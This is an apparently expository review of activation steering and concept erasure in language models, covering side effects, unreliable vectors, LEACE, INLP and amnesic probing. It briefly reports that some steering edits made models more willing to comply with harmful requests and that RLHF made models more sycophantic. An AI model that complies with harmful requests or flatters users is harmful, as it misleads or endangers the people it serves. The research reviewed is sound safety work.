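Prompting was best at suppressing concepts in every test, including in the 2B model at layer 10, where the RePS vector had been better at adding them. RePS helped only in the two larger models, even though its training includes deleting the concept. However, RePS suppression generally resisted adversarial users better than a prompt did.

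One of Hsu and colleagues' tasks also involved suppression, requiring the models to avoid repetition. Without help, they managed this at most 16% of the time. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised this to 94%, but LoRA and a prompt both reached 97%. Constant steering reached only 59%.

The evidence on suppression is mixed. Steering worked well against toxicity in small models continuing text written by others, while prompts worked as well or better in chat models responding to requests. The insulting chatbot is closer to the second case, though results for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge may not apply to insults.

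All these scores are also averages over small samples. Wu, Yu and colleagues used ten requests per concept, and half of those were used to choose the steering strength. If a repaired chatbot still insulted people in 1 of every 1,000 replies, a test of ten replies would miss it 99% of the time.

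## What else changes when a model is steered, and how often does it fail?

Steering often has unintended effects on other behaviours, and even when it works on average, it can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A vector meant to stop a chatbot's insults might also change its answers to political questions, or make it ruder to a minority of customers. These failures depend on the combination of model, method and behaviour, so developers can't assume an edit that was safe in one model will be safe in another.

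### Side effects across nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards one goal at a time and measured the effects on 18 datasets. These cover refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement.

They tested five methods: directional ablation, its affine variant, contrastive activation addition, adding a principal component of the activations, and LAT, which adds the principal component of differences between randomly paired activations at several layers.

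Two formulas summarise the results. If y is a model's score on a dataset before steering, from 0 to 1, and y′ is its score afterwards, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

side effects = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

Raising a target score from 80% to 84% closes 4 of the remaining 20 points, so the effectiveness is 0.2. The second formula squares each change, so rises and falls don't cancel, unplanned improvements also count as side effects, and large changes get more weight. If one of four other scores falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the result is 10 points.

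Steering reduced hallucination unevenly. For claims with no support in the prompt or the training data, contrastive activation addition and the principal component improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% over its baseline, but no method had much effect in Gemma or Qwen. For answers that contradict a supplied text, some methods worked well in some models. Steering reduced bias more consistently, but even the successful edits closed less than 20% of the remaining gap. The models already scored well on bias, so only the harder cases may have been left. The most effective edits made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and these had widespread side effects.

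Whatever the steering goal, social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Some social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%. When Siu and colleagues steered against answers that conflict with a supplied text, Gemma's answers agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama's with right-leaning ones, so a developer who had tested only Gemma would have predicted the wrong direction for Llama. Across the models, hallucination steering shifted political answers by anywhere from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

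The effects also depended on the method. In Llama, contrastive activation addition and steering with the principal component both reduced unsupported claims. Steering with the principal component also reduced conflicts with supplied text, but contrastive activation addition increased them.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points in every case, but Siu and colleagues had filtered out stronger settings, so the result is reassuring only for fairly gentle steering. Raj also limited the damage to general ability, but steering still worsened performance on school mathematics.

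Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by side effects. An edit that achieves almost nothing can score well on this ratio if it disturbs other behaviours even less. For example, LAT had the highest ratio for bias in Qwen, 8.37, although it reduced bias only slightly.

### Why one push changes several behaviours

Siu and colleagues suggest that concepts share directions. An activation with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model encodes more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. For example, three concepts can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Moving an activation one unit along the first direction then changes its component along each of the others by cos 120° = −0.5. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but the unintended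 changes still grow with the strength of the push.

They call this a "candidate hypothesis" because they measured behaviour and did not isolate the overlapping concepts. To establish it, they would have to find the concepts behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector contains them. The theory of superposition also comes from toy models. Other explanations fit the same results. The positive and negative examples may also differ in tone or topic, so the vector may include those differences. Steering can also disrupt attention, as Luo and colleagues found when they added vectors to attention queries.

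Some side effects depend on a vector's direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. General damage from disturbing the activations would not explain this.

Raj tested whether the cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors predicts how steering with one affects the other behaviour. He steered with the vector for each of seven behaviours and measured the other six. Each added vector was a fifth as long as a typical activation. Repeating this at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the other behaviour. When Raj ignored signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which could easily be chance. Similarity therefore weakly predicted the direction of a side effect but told almost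 nothing about its size.

Overlap can matter much more for a particular side effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on safety training in five of six models. Developers can therefore compare vectors to spot possible problems, but they still have to measure behaviour.

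### Inputs that move the wrong way

Suppose a vector lowers the chatbot's insult score by 3 points on 60 customer messages and raises it by 2 points on the other 40. The average falls by 1 point, so the vector looks successful, even though it makes the chatbot ruder on 40% of the messages.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that steering often moves a model's answers in the wrong direction. They tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which means that the vector pushed the model away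 from the target answer.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better when the target answer was B in a dataset on corrigibility, and when it was A in one on self-awareness. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so randomising the examples is not enough to prevent it. The letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

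They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is awkward for developers, who usually steer a model because they want it to behave differently.

### Predicting failure from the examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that a steering vector would be unreliable in the activations used to build it. Using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets, Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 separate questions.

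One warning sign is disagreement between the pairs. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i and v is the average of those differences, then

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32, so the steering vector is a poor description of either pair.

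The other warning sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations. Braun measured each activation's position along v, then compared the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. The groups were fully separate in the datasets that were easiest to steer and overlapped heavily in the hardest ones.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and clearer separation both predicted larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Developers can compute both measures before steering the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related result for sparse autoencoders, where geometry predicted how easily a feature could be steered, and how often features were active together added little to the prediction.

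Collecting more examples would probably not fix the unreliable vectors. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500. Braun also wrote the examples in seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

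Braun concludes that some behaviours are not well approximated by a single direction. The evidence fits this explanation, but it is correlational and comes from multiple-choice answers in one older model.

### One setting for every prompt

A company can't retune its steering vector for every customer, so Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one steering strength for each method and kept it fixed. To pass, a method had to control the target behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changed.

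How well steering worked varied greatly by method and model, even on ordinary prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition raised accuracy on a hallucination dataset from 58% to 84%, while two methods based on principal components lowered it to 28%. In the 13B version, contrastive activation addition left accuracy at 58%.

Ding and colleagues then combined the three tests for contrastive activation addition and Inference-Time Intervention in four models, using a dataset on refusal. Most of the eight combinations of method and model improved on the unsteered model, but all eight failed the control test, which also required a high enough score and consistent results across questions. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability in all four models, but Inference-Time Intervention did not preserve it in any of them.

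Only one combination, contrastive activation addition in Gemma 7B, passed the test with changed prompts. The test is less informative than it looks because the models may have been unable to read the prompts that determined the result. It uses each method's worst result, which in all eight cases came from prompts encoded in Base64, a format that turns text into strings of letters and digits. On those prompts, the models' average probability for the target answer was 0.46 to 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. The Gemma combination passed because its score on ordinary prompts was only 0.58, so it could fall less.

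Tests that change the prompt in more natural ways are better evidence. Adding a role to the prompt lowered the hallucination score of contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.78 to 0.67, but raised the refusal score in the 13B model from 0.75 to 0.86. Ordinary prompt wording can therefore make steering work better or worse.

### Losing knowledge while changing style

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much performance models lose when their style is steered while they answer factual questions. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request into edits to sparse-autoencoder features. They tested 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic, on 171 MMLU questions, and had the models reason before answering. An AI judge scored style and coherence, each out of 5.

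| Method | 8B: style | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: style | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did but greatly reduced accuracy and coherence. In the 8B Llama model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards concise answers, 32.2% towards humour, and 24.7% towards an educational style, which is about what guessing would give. Some of the lost accuracy came from replies that didn't answer in the required format.

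The prompt preserved the 70B model's accuracy partly because it barely changed the style, raising the style score by 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A fairer test would match the two methods for style and then compare accuracy. Even so, a fall of nearly 20 points in the smaller model would be unacceptable for most uses.

### Ways to limit the damage

**Steering only when needed can limit side effects.** Siu and colleagues replaced their filter on strong steering settings with CAST, which steers only when a prompt resembles a chosen type. Removing the filter alone often more than doubled the side effects. With CAST, steering against hallucination typically worked best, and side effects were only slightly larger than with the filter. In Gemma, conditional ablation reduced hallucination by 54.5% on questions about texts that contradict themselves.

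The condition was less useful for bias because questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it, so steering often switched on when it shouldn't have. A condition also can't prevent side effects on the prompts that trigger it, and the token-by-token gates used against toxic text have the same weakness. For example, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made Llama more biased, less accurate on moral questions and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

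**Train the vector to need less intervention.** *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduces a method that edits only a few prompt tokens and trains the strength α together with the direction v, so developers don't have to search for a strength afterwards. The difficulty is that each affects how fast the other should learn. If a training step changes α by Δα and v by Δv, the edit αv changes by

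(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

When α is large, even a small change in v alters the edit a lot, so v needs a lower learning rate. For activations with n numbers, the paper recommends starting with α proportional to √n (64 when n is 4,096) and the entries of v proportional to 1/√n, and scaling their learning rates the same way. Developers still have to tune the constants, but once per layer instead of once per vector.

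These vectors outperformed vectors applied throughout the reply on the AxBench test of adding concepts. They also better balanced preserving general ability with resisting users' attempts to suppress the concept. Limiting the edit may sometimes weaken control, as in Zhu and Zhu's tests of short edits.

If a steering vector mixes several concepts, developers could split it into parts and remove the ones they don't want. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took each token's activation in the positive examples and subtracted the most similar activation from the negative examples. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder to approximate each difference as a sum of a few shared parts. To identify what a part represented, they steered the model with it and had an AI judge compare the replies with unsteered ones.

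They tested this in two models, on medical text and on safe and unsafe replies. The parts had consistent and distinguishable effects, and removing selected parts from a difference-of-means vector changed the model's behaviour in targeted ways. This is good evidence that one vector can contain several separable behaviours. However, developers can remove a part only if they recognise it as unwanted, and few would think to check a hallucination vector for a political shift.

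### Fine-tuning has side effects too

Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which supervised fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened a model's fairness, its safeguards against toxic language and its general safety. In other studies they cite, RLHF made models more sycophantic, more politically biased and less truthful. A company that trains its chatbot to stop insulting people therefore needs to check for many of the same side effects as a company that uses steering.

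Direct comparisons don't consistently favour steering or fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues added concepts to Gemma 2 2B's replies, full fine-tuning reduced relevance by 0.68 points out of 2, slightly more than any steering method with a worthwhile effect, while LoRA reduced it by only 0.30. LoRA damaged general knowledge far more than steering did in Siddique and colleagues' bias experiment, but far less when Hsu and colleagues trained a 70B model to refuse toxic requests.

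Steering is easier to undo than full fine-tuning. But *SteeringSafety* compares steering methods only with one another, so it can't show whether fine-tuning a model to hallucinate less would change its political and social behaviour less than steering does.

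## If a probe can no longer read a concept, is the concept gone?

The concept is not necessarily gone. The LEACE method's guarantee covers only linear probes, and guarantees against non-linear probes hold only under ideal conditions. A concept can also become unreadable across all inputs taken together but stay readable within subgroups of them.

### Debiased word vectors

The problem first became clear with word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors trained on Google News articles. The arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To find a gender direction, they took the differences between the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and computed the first principal component. They then removed this direction from the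 vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, so "nurse" lost its gender component but "mother" kept it. They also made each neutral word equally close to both words in pairs like "she" and "he".

The usual measure of a word's bias was its component along the gender direction, so deleting that component guaranteed a good score. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) instead tested whether debiased vectors still grouped by gender. It took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother", and split their debiased vectors into two clusters with k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using gender labels. The clusters still matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

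Debiasing had left most similarities between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it predicted whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female with 88.88% accuracy. A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to favour men by relying on stereotyped words, even after the gender direction was removed. A second debiasing method, which trained new vectors from scratch, hid the bias no better, with 96.53% accuracy on the same test.

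### Deleting one direction after another

If a concept lies along many directions, one remedy is to delete them one after another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and removes the direction of the classifier's weights from the vectors. It repeats both steps on the edited vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

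On word vectors, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs like "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%.

The edited vectors also passed Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, and the type of non-linear classifier they had used predicted gender no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Someone who ran only the first two tests would have concluded that the concept was gone.

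Each round also deletes a direction that may carry other information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Many of these deletions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting only the direction between the two classes' means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the remaining vectors less.

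### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one deletion can be enough. A linear predictor has the form Ah + b, where h is the activation, while a constant predictor gives the same answer for every h. They proved that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Convex losses include squared error and the log loss commonly used to train probes.

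If all the classes have the same mean activation, a linear predictor with a convex loss can do no better than a constant prediction. Convexity means that the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, this average equals its prediction at the class's mean activation, which is the same for every class. Always giving that one prediction would therefore do at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, adjusting the best constant predictor slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the log loss.

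Erasing a concept linearly therefore means making the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all classes. W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the class labels after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The edit whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

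With two classes, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the activations' covariance matrix, which we assume can be inverted, then

h′ = h − [δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)] δ

The edit moves the activation along the difference of means δ, as a steering vector would, but a probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ determines how far. Ordinary directional ablation uses one vector to set both the direction and the distance.

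LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited activations of any affine edit (one of the form Ah + b) that makes the class means equal. This holds for ordinary distance and for every other distance that comes from an inner product. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The class means differ only in the first number. Ablation sets the first number to 0, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, an average squared change of 0.36. This also makes the class means equal, because the second number has the same mean in both classes. But a small distance does not guarantee a small effect on the model's text.

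When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance afterward.

### A concept that no linear predictor can see

Two classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), class B consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and no linear predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

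The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. The rule "A if x + y is greater than 1" is 75% accurate because it misclassifies only one of the four points, (−1, −1), which is far on the wrong side of the line. If we turn x + y − 1 into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 73% on three points but only 5% on the fourth. Its average log loss is 0.997, worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50%.

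The example also shows how a concept can survive within subgroups. When the first coordinate is 1, the second coordinate is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a linear probe trained on this half of the points separates the two classes perfectly. A linear probe can also separate the classes in the other half, but with the opposite rule.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this kind of leak in medical data. A hospital might share numerical encodings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube. The two labels are strongly associated because chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs. After erasure with LEACE, an attack on the whole dataset predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, so a standard audit would have found no extra leak. But chest tubes were still detectable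 among patients with the same diagnosis.

They proved that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are associated. Any edit that makes the concept linearly unreadable both overall and within each diagnosis also destroys the linear information about the diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE equalises the means only within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on the medical task. The chatbot's developers face a similar choice, since insults may be common in complaints and rare elsewhere.

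LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, so developers also have to test on new data. As He and colleagues point out, a logistic probe fully trained on the fitting examples is guaranteed to give the same answer for every input, so its failure to detect the concept is no evidence about new conversations.

### How later layers can rebuild a concept

A transformer's later layers are non-linear, so they can make an erased concept linearly readable again. In the four-point example, two MLP neurons are enough to do this. One outputs x + y when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −x − y. Their outputs add up to 2 for both points in class A and 0 for both points in class B. If the MLP writes this total to the residual stream, the class means differ again and a linear probe at the next layer can read the class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network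 Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) cites earlier work for the general point that a downstream model may infer an erased concept from the information that remains.

Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased the concept at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, and run the edited activations through that layer. They then fit a new edit to the result and continue through the model. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so edits fitted separately to the unedited model could miss a concept that reappears in a different form.

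They removed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models this way, and measured how many bits the models needed per byte of text, where lower is better. In LLaMA 7B, this rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech.

This is good evidence that the edit removed something important, but the size of the loss is harder to interpret. Pythia 6.9B's loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits it would have if it predicted tokens only from their overall frequency. Missing grammatical information alone should not make a model worse than that, so the edit presumably also disrupted other computations. An older erasure method raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits, so the loss also depends on the method used.

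Concept scrubbing edits the input to each layer, so a layer can still reconstruct the concept from non-linear traces and use it before the next edit. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with these edits in place would learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

### Shrinking is not erasing

Some edits only make a concept's signal smaller. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied one based on conceptors, which are soft filters fitted to the way activations vary when a trait such as sycophancy is present. If the activations have variance λ along a direction, the edit multiplies their deviation from the trait's average by

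β / (1 + α²λ)

The aperture α sets how strongly the filter shrinks directions with high variance, and the gain β then rescales every direction. At settings taken from earlier work (α = 0.05 and β = 2), the filter shrank no direction by more than about 17%, and the gain doubled every direction. The complete edit therefore enlarged every deviation by a factor of at least 1.66 in all 21 combinations of three models and seven traits.

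Even without the gain, shrinking would not hide a trait from a new probe. If the filter multiplies a component by 0.83, the probe can divide its weight by 0.83 and get the same reading. Only multiplying by zero is irreversible. An old probe might fail because its weights no longer suit the new scale, so Razdan and Balamurugan trained a fresh probe after each edit. They used separate examples to fit the edit, train the probe and test it. The table gives the average accuracy over the models and traits, where 0.5 is chance:

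| Edit | Accuracy of a fresh probe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
| Soft filter | 0.893 |
| LEACE, one direction | 0.663 |
| One random direction deleted | 0.893 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 |
| 20 random directions deleted | 0.891 |

The soft filter made no difference. LEACE and INLP removed much of the readable signal, but neither brought the probe down to chance. One likely reason is that each edit was fitted to only 120 examples, while each activation has well over a thousand numbers, so means that are equal on those examples may differ on new ones.

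No text was generated after LEACE or INLP was applied, so the table doesn't show whether the models behaved differently. The soft filter was tested on generated text by comparing the complete edit with a version that kept the gain but not the filter. The replies differed in 285 of 480 pairs, but the filter did not consistently reduce the traits.

### Erasing non-linear traces

In the four-point example, we could add the product of the coordinates as a third coordinate. The class means would then differ, and a linear method could delete the difference. Kernel methods extend this idea to very large sets of non-linear features without listing them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used several kernels to erase gender from word vectors, then trained a network to turn the edited features back into ordinary vectors.

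Erasing gender mostly worked against a classifier that used the same kernel as the erasure, but not against other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings predicted gender with 59% accuracy on average, while one with a polynomial kernel but different settings was 98% accurate. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender with 97% accuracy after each of the seven types of erasure, including two that combined several kernels.

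Protection transfers poorly because each kernel represents different features. In the four-point example, the product of the coordinates and the size of their sum both reveal the class, so blocking a classifier that uses one does not block a classifier that uses the other. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still called the problem largely open and warned that non-linear edits can also damage unrelated information.

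Newer methods try to make the edited representation statistically independent of the concept, which would prevent any classifier from recovering it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a series of small networks that gradually reduce a measure of dependence while trying to preserve other information. They tested several non-linear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. With BERT, probes could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but their accuracy was close to chance after the new method.

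Erasing a concept can also remove other useful information. In one test, erasing gender from BERT's encodings of biographies without using profession labels reduced accuracy on professions to about 56%, according to a comparison in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The loss depends on the model, though. Akbari and colleagues erased gender with only a mild loss when they used encodings from a larger model, DeepSeek 7B, and had profession labels available.

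In that later work, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham reduced the side effects with an autoencoder. One network compresses the activation into a code, and a second reconstructs the activation from the code and a gender label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain gender, and training penalises any dependence between the code and gender. For the BERT biographies, this kept profession accuracy at about 74%, while gender accuracy was about 56%, near chance. Gender was removed less completely from Llama 3.2 1B, where gender accuracy was about 63%.

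The code provably contains everything except the concept if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is rarely true of gender and profession. Training does not guarantee either of the first two conditions, so developers still have to rely on probes.

Using such a code in a running language model is also difficult. When Simai and colleagues replaced whole activations with reconstructed ones, small errors could build up from token to token. To reduce toxicity in Qwen2.5 7B, they instead reconstructed each activation twice, once with a toxic label and once with a non-toxic label, and added the difference between the two to the original activation. This method is a form of steering, and the guarantee of erasure does not cover it.

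Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier from reading a concept without destroying other information, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Any probe without the key would do no better than guessing, even though the concept was still there.

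## Does erasing a representation stop the behaviour?

Erasing a representation sometimes stops the behaviour, but a probe's failure to find the representation afterwards doesn't show that the behaviour has stopped. Suppose the developers of the insulting chatbot delete a direction that encodes insults. The insults may continue because the model doesn't use that direction to write replies, or because it holds another copy elsewhere. Even if the insults stop, this doesn't prove that the model was using the direction to produce them. The edit may have damaged the model's writing in general, or it may have cancelled the insults through a route that the model doesn't normally use, leaving the normal route intact.

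### Readable but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested in *Amnesic Probing* whether the older model BERT uses the grammatical information that probes can read from it. They took BERT's final activation for each word, deleted one property with INLP, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. They also gave the model the labels for the deleted property and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

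In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
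| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe correctly classified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

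This result applies only to the edited layer. Deleting phrase boundaries at BERT's middle layers instead, with the target word hidden, did make prediction worse. A model may use information in earlier layers and still encode it in later ones without using it there.

The effect also varied widely between parts of speech, which the averages don't show. With the target word hidden, deleting 12-class part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on verbs only from 47% to 35%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". An edit to the chatbot could likewise stop one kind of insult and barely affect another.

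### Damage that looks like erasure

The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because INLP deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which left little for the model to use. Deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with gentler edits. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, running from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions:

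| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than deleting the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection and LEACE, deleting the property did more harm than random deletion in all three, but much less harm than it did with INLP. Deleting the 12-class part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP and by only 4 with LEACE, which suggests that most of INLP's effect came from damage to other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels for grammatical role, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection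 and LEACE, and 87% after INLP.

The random control is also flawed because it matches the number of directions deleted but not the size of the change. A concept's directions may carry much more of the variation between activations than random ones do, so deleting them could disturb the model more even if the model doesn't use the concept.

The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* used the same kind of control. In all seven models, which are now old, erasing part of speech raised prediction error by at least 1.04 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it by at most 0.09. But almost every word depends on part of speech, so the experiment is a poor guide to narrower concepts such as insults. *LEACE* calls for tests that erase narrower concepts and measure behaviour.

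The erasure method also affects which layer a concept seems to matter in. *LEACE* repeats an amnesic probing experiment, erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. Erasing with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Developers using these results to choose a layer to edit would pick a different one with INLP than with LEACE.

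### A bias that returned after retraining

*LEACE* also tested gender bias, which is closer to the behaviours developers want to stop. A linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's encodings of their biographies. It identified some professions more reliably in men and others in women, with a typical gap of 0.198 (on a scale where 1 means always right for one gender and never for the other). Erasing gender from the encodings reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

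The experimenters then trained a new classifier on the erased encodings. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining only this simple classifier therefore brought back about two-thirds of the bias that erasure had removed, even though linear probes still could not detect gender in the encodings. Gender may still have been detectable among people in the same profession, and the new classifier could presumably use that information.

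### When other layers compensate

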